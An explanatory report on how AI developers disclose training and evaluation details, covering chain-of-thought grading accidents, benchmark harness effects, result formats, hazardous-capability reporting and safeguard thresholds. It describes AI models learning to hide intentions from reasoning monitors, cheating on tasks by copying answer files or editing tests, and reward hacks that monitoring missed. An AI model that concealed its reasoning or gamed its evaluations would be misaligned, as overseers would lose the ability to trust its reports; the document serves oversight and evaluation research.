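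An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), also looks for biases in preference data, by turning the data into a list of written principles. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their own method, though this comparison calls for some caution because they invented one of the methods being compared. Either method could provide a short, standard summary for a structured record. A company could run the analysis on private data and publish the list of preferences without releasing the conversations.

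### Whether graders saw the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This can reveal things the answer doesn't, as when Opus 5 settled on 0.85 in its reasoning but submitted 0.82. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone, but that changes in training might make the reasoning less revealing.

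One such change is to let graders see the model's reasoning. If a model writes that it plans to cheat and gets a low score for it, training may make it stop cheating, or only stop writing about it. After enough training that only stops the writing, reasoning that doesn't mention cheating would no longer be good evidence of good behaviour. A reader who wants to rely on the reasoning therefore needs to know whether it ever affected the score.

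Anthropic's disclosures show how hard it is to say reliably whether a model was trained on its chain of thought. On December 5, 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. The following April, in the risk update for Mythos Preview, it disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected office tasks, tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering environments. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Separately, filters with access to the reasoning had helped select some of the fine-tuning data.

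*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the non-profit AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists two more incidents. A different error exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided how much it wanted to avoid this. Redwood thanked Anthropic for its openness but thought a few hours' work should have been enough to notice the 8% error in the earlier models.

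Redwood suggested inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. That would have worked well for the larger error, because if 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 will miss them all only about once in 4,000 tries. But the smaller error affected less than 0.01% of episodes, and a sample of 100 would miss that about 99 times in 100. Redwood also suggested changing only the reasoning and checking whether the score changes, a test that software can run at scale.

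In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, partly because OpenAI's models were so willing to write about their intentions to misbehave. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. Redwood's guess from the models' behaviour was reasonable, and even well-informed outsiders couldn't have done much better without OpenAI's training records.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* covers the later case. OpenAI had built a system to detect this kind of training automatically, and when OpenAI scanned past runs, it found that some graders had seen the models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the scores, and the models' reasoning remained about as useful for monitoring as before. OpenAI repeated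 the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same result, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood mostly agreed that the damage was probably small. Its reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had, but couldn't rule out a rare effect. If the model had mentioned a hidden goal in one affected episode in a thousand, and the grader had penalized it only in those episodes, the model could have learned to stop mentioning the goal without any change in OpenAI's measurements.

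How likely that is depends partly on the amount of training, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case the affected 1.5% would be 150 billion tokens. If access to the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in at most 1% of the affected episodes, up to 1.5 billion tokens could have pushed the model in the wrong direction.

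A yes-or-no field is therefore too crude. If Larkfield trained Alder Chat 3.0 to reason in writing, its entry might look like this:

```
Reasoning seen by graders:       yes, by mistake
Share of episodes:               3%
Tasks affected:                  spreadsheets
Total episodes:                  withheld
Reasoning seen by data filters:  no
How Larkfield checked:           changed the reasoning and rescored
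                                 2,000 episodes
Earlier models affected:         none found
```

The last line matters because developers often train new models on the answers of older ones. Redwood's reviewer thought that habits inherited from older models, or training on the answers alone, could plausibly do more than these accidents did to make a model's reasoning less trustworthy.

Even a perfect entry would not show how much a model's reasoning reveals, so developers should also report a direct measurement. OpenAI has added such results to the system cards of several existing models, including o3 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and released many of its tests for others to use. The subject became more pressing with GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's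 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report how much a model's reasoning reveals. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the report goes to the AI Office.

### Reasons for withholding

Anthropic gives some of its reasons for secrecy in the Opus 5 card. It had asked another Claude model to check a draft of the alignment assessment, and the instructions explained that the company didn't want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing Opus 5 or publish claims it couldn't stand behind. The risk update for Mythos Preview marks several passages as redacted to protect intellectual property.

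Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold the data itself, because environments and preference judgements are expensive to make and a competitor could train on them. But a competitor gains almost nothing from learning whether graders saw the reasoning, or that annotators tended to reject uncertain answers. Facts like the total amount of reinforcement learning are harder to decide on, because they are valuable to both competitors and safety reviewers. A broad range might be enough for a reviewer, who mainly needs to know whether the affected part of training was closer to a million tokens or a billion.

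Privacy is the strongest argument against releasing conversations, since people tell chatbots about their health, families and employers. Releasing annotation data can also put annotators' privacy at risk. Movva and colleagues could estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, unlike the majority, only because the dataset labels each person's choices with an identifier. Combined with details such as country and politics, those identifiers might make some people recognisable. These privacy concerns don't justify withholding annotators' instructions or the number of preference pairs.

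The argument that disclosure could enable misuse is harder for an outsider to judge. A detailed list of the dangerous requests a company used in refusal training might help someone find requests the company missed. General descriptions seem less risky, and Anthropic has publicly described the kinds of reward hack its monitoring failed to catch.

A developer with a good reason not to publish something can still show it to an outside reviewer. Brundage and his co-authors (2026) argue in a paper on auditing AI companies that outsiders can't reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. OpenAI took a small step towards addressing this when it shared an early draft about the grading error with Redwood and added answers to all of the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. The reviewer still wrote that the result wouldn't convince anyone who assumed that OpenAI was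 choosing its evidence selectively.

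## Reporting test results so that others can compare and repeat them

According to its record, Alder Chat 2.1 fixes 71% of the faulty programs in Mendcode 1.1. A buyer who wants to check that number, or compare it with another model's, can't do much with it yet. Larkfield would have to add something like this:

```
Model:         Alder Chat 2.1, version dated 3 March 2026
Tasks:         all 200 programs in Mendcode 1.1
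Prompt:        full text linked; includes one worked example
Temperature:   0.7
Token limit:   16,000 per program
Harness:       Larkfield Runner 4.2; model can run code
Scoring rule:  first attempt passes every hidden test
Runs:          5; average 71%, lowest 68%, highest 74%
Run by:        Larkfield
Overlap:       9 of the 200 programs found in training data
```

Without these details, readers can't rule out that Larkfield tested a version it never released or left out the 40 hardest programs. A worked example in the prompt often raises a model's score. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, it nearly always picks the most likely one, so a second run gives nearly the same answers. The token limit matters most for models that reason at length. If Alder Chat uses up its 16,000 tokens before it writes the repair, it fails the task.

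The harness is the software that presents the tasks to the model, gives it tools and scores its answers. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score, even on a multiple-choice test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the general-knowledge test MMLU in one harness and 48.8 in another.

The number of tasks and runs shows how much of a score could be luck. If *p* is the share of tasks solved and *n* the number of tasks, the standard error is roughly

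√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.71 × 0.29 / 200) ≈ 0.032

or about 3 percentage points. On another 200 programs of the same difficulty, Alder Chat could easily have scored 65% or 77%, so a rival's 74% is weak evidence that the rival is better.

The entry on overlap lets a reader work out how much memorisation could have helped. An average of 71% is 142 of the 200 programs. If Alder Chat had memorised the repairs for all nine programs in its training data, it would still have fixed 133 of the other 191, or about 70%. If the overlap had been 90 programs, memorisation could have accounted for most of the 142 repairs, and the score would have been a poor measure of how well the system repairs new programs.

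Model cards often contain some of these details, but seldom in a form that makes two models easy to compare. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards, which together with the release pages and evaluation reports came to about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Some were mostly about capabilities and others mostly about safety, and many of the tests were the developer's own. A company may have good reasons to create a new test, such as when models have nearly reached the top score on the old one, but two companies can then each publish dozens of results with hardly any from the same tests.

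### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores that the model received on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day in September 2026. The benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar games whose rules it has to work out, and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people take.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
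|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps as it plays | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | Its earlier reasoning, compressed when the conversation gets long |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |

With the Standard harness, Astra had to rely on its own notes about what it had already worked out, whereas the adapter let it continue from its earlier reasoning. The adapter also saved money, presumably because the model repeated less work.

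OpenAI had noticed the effect before it released Astra. In July, it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes the effect of settings that keep and compress GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. In one of the games, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

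The harness affected Astra's score more than the model's reasoning effort setting did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9%. Many people compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and The Next Web admits that its launch coverage did too. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. That is still about eight times Sol's score, so the headline attributing the number to the harness rather than the model overstates the harness's effect.

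Both of Astra's scores are useful. A company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own service, with those two settings on, should expect something closer to the adapter result. A researcher comparing models from several companies needs scores from a harness that runs them all the same way. A record that gave only one score and didn't name the harness could badly mislead either reader.

Readers also can't correct for the harness afterwards, because its effect varies from model to model. Batzner and colleagues compared two harnesses that let a model use tools, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark. Claude Code was cheaper with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but switching to it raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's.

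Summaries easily lose the name of the harness. Campsie and colleagues tried to make models easier to compare by fitting the most useful facts about each one onto something the size of a trading card. The format probably helps for most entries, but the ARC-AGI-3 entry on their card for Astra gives only the benchmark's name, a few words about what it measures and the number 99.9. A reader who compared this card with an older model's could repeat the mistake that so many people made at launch.

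### When the model cheats

The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

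The horizon is shorter if cheating counts as failure than if it counts as success. It is hard to say which is right, because a model that finds the answer file and copies it hasn't shown whether it can do the task. Someone who wants to know how much honest work to expect from the model might prefer the lowest figure, while someone worried about what it could do if it tried might give more weight to the higher ones.

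The longest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the shortest, so a reader could learn very little here from a time horizon reported without its scoring rule. A record for such a test should include how many attempts involved cheating, how the tester detected it, and what the result would have been under the other rules. For a program-repair test like Mendcode, Larkfield could report how often Alder Chat edited the tests instead of the program.

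### A shared format for results

Every Eval Ever is both a format for storing test results and a public database of results in that format. Batzner and colleagues designed it with feedback from about 150 researchers. Each record describes one run of a test on one model, in five blocks:

| Block | What it records |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, their relationship to the developer, and whether the result comes from a run or from a document such as a paper |
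| Model | The model's name and the service or software that ran it |
| Settings | Temperature, token limit and similar choices |
| Results | The score, its possible range, whether higher is better, and the uncertainty |
| Individual answers (optional) | Each prompt, the model's answer and its score |

The fourth block prevents some simple mistakes. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of how often a model produces toxic text and poor on a test of coding, so software needs to know which direction is better. Even a metric's name can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and lower is better. The usual calculation adds up the model's prediction errors to get a total, *L*, and divides by the length of the text, *N*:

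perplexity = e^(*L*/*N*)

Some programs calculate perplexity per token and others per word. For Llama 2 7B on the same text, the first method gives 5.47 and the second 8.79, although the model's predictions are identical. Someone who measured the original model per token and a compressed copy per word could conclude that compression had ruined it.

Records can be incomplete because Batzner and colleagues require only a few fields. A stricter rule would have excluded most existing results. Converters turn the output of three widely used harnesses (HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI) into the format, and other contributors have written converters for leaderboards. When two sources report different results, as they do for LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both.

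By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results on 22,235 models, by Batzner and colleagues' count. The true number of models must be lower, because their list of the most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet".

The records are least complete on the details a person would most need to repeat a test. When the 31 source formats are weighted equally, only 23% of records include temperature and token limit. The service that ran the model is missing or unknown for about 98% of all results, though the same weights can give different answers on different services.

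Some of the facts missing from the database may well be in the original reports. About 71% of the runs came through alphaXiv, a site built around research papers. A paper can give the sampling temperature in an appendix, and the person or program that copies the table of scores may never look there.

The optional block of individual answers is probably the most valuable part. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared their results with the official ones, answer by answer. On one benchmark, the two runs contained different questions because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. On another, the official answers from the Pythia model were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers that scored a little higher. The totals alone would have made the second case look like a slightly better run of a weak model. Sharing the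 answers also saves money, since repeating every run in the database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars by a conservative estimate.

### Evaluation Cards

Readers need more than a common format to judge which results to trust. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that takes results from Every Eval Ever, adds descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and shows warnings beside each score. The website is based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who test models or use the results in policy work.

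They began by replacing the usual trio of model, benchmark and score, because a benchmark's name often covers several different tests. Each score on the site has a path with five levels. Here is the path for GPT-5's score of 99.4% "on MATH":

| Level | What it is | For this score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A published collection that combines several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
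| Benchmark | One test with its own tasks and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced math |
| Metric | The rule that produces the number | Accuracy |

A benchmark doesn't have to belong to a composite. The path lets a reader trace a broad claim about mathematics to one accuracy figure on one set of problems, and it stops software from averaging scores that only share a name. Elsewhere in the paper, the Artificial Analysis score for GPT-5 on MATH-500 is 98.9%. That score and the one the path leads to may come from different reasoning settings, but a reader can't tell because the path doesn't include the model's settings.

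The site then calculates four signals.

Under **Reproducibility**, the site checks whether a result includes the settings needed to repeat the test. For most tests, these are temperature and token limit. For tests in which the model works through a long task with tools, the site also looks for the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. It flags a result if any required field is missing. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, it flagged 48,698, or 96.5%.

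This signal is too lenient because a result can pass without the text of the prompt, which anyone repeating the test would need. It is also too strict for some multiple-choice tests, which compare the probabilities that the model gives to each option. The model generates no text in these tests, so temperature is irrelevant. A "not applicable" code would separate these cases from real omissions.

**Completeness** measures how well the record describes the benchmark itself, including its purpose, data, scoring and known limitations. The schema has 28 fields. A simple field scores 1 if it is filled and 0 if it is empty, a field with several parts scores the fraction that is filled, and the benchmark's score is the average:

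*C* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₂₈) / 28

The median documentation score for 635 benchmarks was 10.7%, equivalent to three filled fields. Much of this result comes from how Reuel and colleagues collected the documentation, although they conclude that documentation is thin. They took the descriptions from a separate project, Auto-BenchmarkCards, in which a language model writes them from papers and other public sources. Only 211 of the benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. The median benchmark therefore scores badly mainly because nobody has yet generated a description for it, even though its creators may have documented it well.

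**Provenance** shows whether the developer, an outsider or both together produced a result and whether anyone else has reported it. It also lists risks associated with the benchmark. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. Results from the developer alone were most common for tests of tool use (15.1%) and rare for safety tests (0.8%).

**Comparability** looks for scores that disagree. It takes the highest and lowest scores for the same model, benchmark and metric, and flags them if

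(highest − lowest) / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale) > 0.05

If Larkfield reported 71% on Mendcode and a university got 64%, the site would flag the difference, which is 7% of the scale. The site compares results between organisations and between different setups within one organisation. Where possible, it lists the settings that differed.

The same threshold applies to every metric and does not account for random variation between runs. Alder Chat's five runs on Mendcode ranged from 68% to 74%, so two organisations that each ran the test once, in exactly the same way, could set off the warning.

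Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 of 181 groups reported by several organisations (51.9%). They also say that this happened in 7.2% of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter. They call the two figures equivalent, which can't be right as stated. The most likely explanation is that most of the 900 pairs had no two scores on the same metric, so the software could compare only the 181 groups. If so, about half of the comparable results disagreed, and nobody knows whether the others did.

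Some of the disagreements are large. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, QwQ-32B has a score of 76.4 in one source, 70.4 in another and 12.0 in a third. The 12.0 is so far from the other scores that it probably reflects the test setup more than the model. For "Llama 3.2", the scores are 20.9% and 61.8%, but that name covers several models of different sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one.

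Matching names is a weakness of the whole project. In hand-checked samples, the software identified models correctly 98.3% of the time, metrics 86.7% and benchmarks 77.4%. If it treats two spellings of a benchmark as two benchmarks, a result that two organisations confirmed will look like two results with one reporter each. If it merges two different benchmarks, it will report disagreements that don't exist. These errors could make both the 98.2% and the 51.9% too high.

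The totals in the paper vary slightly too. The abstract gives 101,843 results and ten interviews, while the main text gives 101,955 and twelve. These differences don't affect the conclusions. According to the text, six models have MMLU-Pro scores that diverge across organisations, but a picture of the website shows 82 out of 172. The paper doesn't explain this larger difference.

### Do developers report less than outsiders?

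*Evaluation Cards* compares developers' records with outside testers' records for 180 pairs of model and benchmark where the database had results from both. On average, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained 0.0%.

The rate of zero across 180 pairs is good evidence that developers don't publish their settings in a form that software collects. To show that they don't publish them at all, someone would have to read the original documents. Some developers surely hide their settings or don't think to publish them, but a rate of zero suggests a common cause, and an obvious candidate is how the results reached the database. An outside tester who uses one of the three main harnesses can convert the log, which includes the settings. A developer's result is more likely to have come from a table in an announcement or a system card, so the settings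 can be missed even if the temperature appears in a footnote.

In *EvalCards* (2025), Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues propose a one-page card that lists the kinds of input and the languages tested, each benchmark with its metric and prompting method, safety tests, and any outside assessment of risks. (EvalCards and Evaluation Cards are separate projects.) The card should also come with a clear way to challenge the results. For three models, they searched the developer's reports, model cards, blog posts and other documentation for enough information to complete a card.

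For OLMo 2 7B Instruct, the researchers found the metric and the number of worked examples in the prompt for nearly every capability test. The work was slow because the scores were spread over several tables and the researchers often had to look up the metric in the paper that introduced the benchmark. An automatic tool could easily have recorded these details as missing. The model's safety score of 80.6 was an average over six datasets, with no separate results for each, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model was weak on any of them.

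The other two cards have gaps. For Gemini Flash 2.0, the researchers couldn't establish the metric or the prompting method for any of the 13 benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they couldn't find the metric for 6 of 11. The Qwen developers announced that training had covered 119 languages, but the researchers could find only 63 in the benchmarks the developers used.

The problem is partly that information is missing and partly that it is hard to collect. Three models are too few to show how much each cause contributes, and all three are now old. Still, the study suggests that a developer as open as the Olmo team could fix most of its share of the problem by putting the information it already publishes into structured fields.

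The cards' format can also introduce errors. They have one column for scores obtained without worked examples in the prompt and another for "alternative prompting". When Dhar and colleagues couldn't tell which method a developer had used, they put the score in the second column. Marking the method "unknown" would have been better, because readers will take the column as a fact about the test.

The Qwen card may contain a more basic mistake. It is labelled as a card for a base model but gives a score of 81.2 on an instruction-following test, and base models usually do badly on such tests. The scores may belong to the finished assistant, which has almost the same name. An exact version identifier in the developer's own table would make this mistake much less likely.

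### Tests that could help an attacker

Disclosing some tests in full would be dangerous. Larkfield's Intrusion Set 4 contains exercises in breaking into computers, and a test of knowledge about biological weapons might contain questions and answers that nobody should publish. The results of these tests are also the ones people most want to check, because developers cite them when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

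*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, written after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and elsewhere. Its criteria fall into six groups. It includes a three-page template for developers, and outsiders can use the standard to grade a report.

| Group | What the report should contain |
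|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger in question, the results that would point to it or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, the origin of the grading criteria, and who or what graded the answers |
| Getting the model's best work | The exact version, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts and tools |
| Model's results | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
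| Comparison | How people scored and who they were, or a reason for having no human comparison and something to use instead |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, forecasts for the near future, the time allowed for studying the results before release, and notable disagreements |

Several of these entries go well beyond the fields in the other formats. The entry on safeguards matters because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score badly by refusing them. Such a score reflects the refusals, which an attacker might find a way around, and is weak evidence of what the model knows. The comparison with people matters because "above the human average" could refer to virologists or to undergraduates.

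A report should also describe any change to a published benchmark. To test its o3 model, OpenAI used ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory protocols, but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but it also made the result impossible to compare properly with scores on the original version.

For hazardous details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend a compromise. The developer leaves them out of the public report and shows them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute. The report then includes a statement from that third party. Larkfield's entry for Intrusion Set 4 might look like this:

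```
Result:            31% of 60 exercises; best of 10 attempts each
Safeguards:        refusal training removed for the test
Sample exercise:   withheld (could help an attacker)
Details shown to:  a national AI safety institute
Reviewer saw:      all 60 exercises, the scoring code and
                   full logs of 50 attempts chosen by the reviewer
Statement:         linked
```

STREAM's first version covers only chemistry and biology, but its authors think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

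This seems better than publishing everything or asking readers to take the developer's word, but its value depends on how specific the reviewer's statement is. "We have reviewed the withheld material" could mean that the reviewer read only a summary. The most important details in the entry are therefore the list of what the reviewer saw and the fact that the reviewer, not Larkfield, chose the 50 logs. A company can still get a reassuring statement by picking a friendly reviewer or giving an honest one only three days. STREAM can't prevent this, though developers who follow it should report how long they allowed for interpreting the results.

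McCaslin and colleagues also stress that the standard applies only to the reporting. A developer could describe a test of 20 easy questions in perfect detail and receive an excellent grade. Readers could still see that the test had 20 questions, and they could see how easy the questions were from the sample question, if the developer could safely print one.

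## Stating the thresholds that trigger safeguards

In Alder Chat's record, Larkfield promises to restrict access before release if a model solves more than half the exercises in Intrusion Set 4. Many real commitments are vaguer, but Larkfield still doesn't specify what danger a score above 50% would indicate, who at the company would decide, or whether a model that scored 49% would be released without restrictions. "Restrict access" could mean checking every customer's identity or only adding a waiting list.

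### A complete entry

Suppose Larkfield writes a better entry for Alder Chat 3.0. It builds 40 simulated company networks, gives the model one attempt to break into each, and records this:

```
Capability:     can break into a small company's network without human help
Test:           Harbour Range 1 (40 simulated networks, one attempt each)
Level:          40% of attempts succeed
Measured:       12 of 40 (30%; 95% interval 18% to 45%)
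Decision rule:  reached if the top of the interval is 40% or higher
Decided by:     head of security; the board can overrule
Finding:        reached
Action:         before release, limit security work to customers
                whose identity Larkfield has checked
Policy:         Larkfield Safety Policy 1.2, 4 May 2026
```

The interval allows for luck. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 (the usual value for a 95% interval), its two ends are

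(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This is called the Wilson interval, and it works better than the simple standard error when there are few attempts. Here it runs from 18% to 45%. The measured rate of 30% is below the 40% threshold, but Larkfield's rule uses the top of the interval, so the threshold counts as reached.

A different rule would have given a different finding from the same test:

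| The threshold is reached if... | Successes needed in 40 attempts | Finding with 12 successes |
|---|---|---|
| the top of the interval is at least 40% | 10 | Reached |
| the measured rate is at least 40% | 16 | Not reached |
| the bottom of the interval is at least 40% | 23 | Not reached |

The rule also affects how much testing a company wants to do. If Larkfield had run 160 attempts and the model had succeeded in 48, the rate would still be 30%, but the interval would narrow to between 23% and 38% and the model would not reach the threshold. Larkfield therefore has a reason to test more. A rule based on the bottom of the interval would give it a reason to test less, because a model could succeed in four out of only five attempts and still not reach the threshold.

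For a dangerous capability, the rule based on the top of the interval seems best because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the company, which can pay for more tests. But the interval accounts only for random variation in the test results. It doesn't account for the chance that Larkfield used poor tools or prompts and the model could have done better, or that real networks are harder to break into than simulated ones.

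### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's 2026 rewrite by the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had by then adopted similar policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which requires them during development too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research.

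Here is how one threshold from each policy fits the parts of Larkfield's entry, leaving out the measurements, which belong to a particular model:

| Part | OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | Anthropic: automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or helps to double the pace of AI progress |
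| Test | Automated tests, then closer study by experts if needed | None fixed in advance |
| Level | Set in advance for each automated test, but not listed in the framework | Costs within a factor of five of the staff's, or double the earlier pace |
| Decision rule | Judgement based on all the evidence | Judgement based on all the evidence |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
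| Action | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Security projects, logging and analysis of all critical AI development, and published risk reports |

OpenAI comes closest to a measurable rule in its automated tests. Before testing a model, it sets an "indicative threshold" for each test, a score that suggests the model may have the capability. The safety group then reviews the scores and can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence, such as a trial by outside experts. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do because people keep finding better ways to use models after release, which is another argument for a cautious decision rule.

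*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the tests in detail. Without the indicative thresholds, an outsider who sees a model's score can't tell whether that score should have worried the safety group.

Anthropic's automated research threshold contains more numbers than most, but it isn't much easier to check. "Double the pace" means making two years' progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and more efficient methods each multiply effective resources by three in a year, or by nine together. At double that pace, a model would have to help bring about an 81-fold gain in one year. But the definition names no index for measuring overall progress, and Anthropic would also have to judge whether automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

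Deciding whether a model has reached the higher of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds is almost entirely a matter of judgement. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose help the team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The footnotes clarify the scenario by specifying the team's budget (millions of dollars, for example) and level of training. Nobody can test this directly without developing a weapon, so Anthropic has to rely on safer tests, and reasonable experts could disagree about how much each test shows.

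Both policies also leave some subjects out. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies, so the absence of persuasion from a record of OpenAI's thresholds wouldn't mean that a model had tested as safe. thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific harms that someone has named and can measure. A record can show this limit by listing the subjects a policy doesn't cover.

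### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It made the decision in two steps.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The announcement gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which Astra could act on its own.

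OpenAI didn't know whether Astra was at the Critical level, but it took precautions because the evidence was consistent with that. This resembles Larkfield's rule based on the top of the interval. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, but it doesn't list "cannot rule out" among the safety group's possible conclusions. A structured record should include that option, because a reader who saw only "reached" or "not reached" would have misunderstood Astra's status for most of August.

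On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the level had been reached and described the evidence. Much of the evidence concerns zero-day flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Evidence | Result reported | What a reader couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known flaws | 100% | Whether Astra had seen the answers in training |
| An internal test with 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | Far more successful attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and two new zero-day flaws found along the way | The tasks and the full record of the attempts |
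| Experts' assessment of a well-protected browser | When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped its protections and ran commands on the computer | Which browser, how many attempts, and how the experts set up the test |
| Experts' assessment of a well-protected operating system | An ordinary user gained full control | The same details for the operating system |

OpenAI worried that ExploitBench's flaws might have been in the training data, so it built the internal test. The perfect score is also weak evidence because ExploitBench supplies known flaws, while the threshold concerns flaws that nobody has found yet.

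The experts' findings are much closer to the wording of the threshold, which requires working attacks on flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". But the published evidence covers only one browser, one operating system and V8, a browser component. OpenAI may well have tested more systems than it described. A reader can't tell how many systems would count as "many", and OpenAI published no pass mark.

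Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because naming a product with an unrepaired flaw could help attackers find the flaw. OpenAI was reporting the two V8 flaws to V8's maintainers. Once they publish repairs, outsiders should be able to confirm that the flaws were real, but they still won't be able to confirm that Astra found them unaided.

OpenAI's conclusion could be wrong, but for most readers, wrongly reporting that a model reached a threshold is less dangerous than missing that it did. The mistake can still cause problems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A company that sells security tools also has some reason to want its model to sound formidable.

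### Did the promised action follow?

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". The framework didn't contain that standard, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described this gap 16 months before it mattered. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

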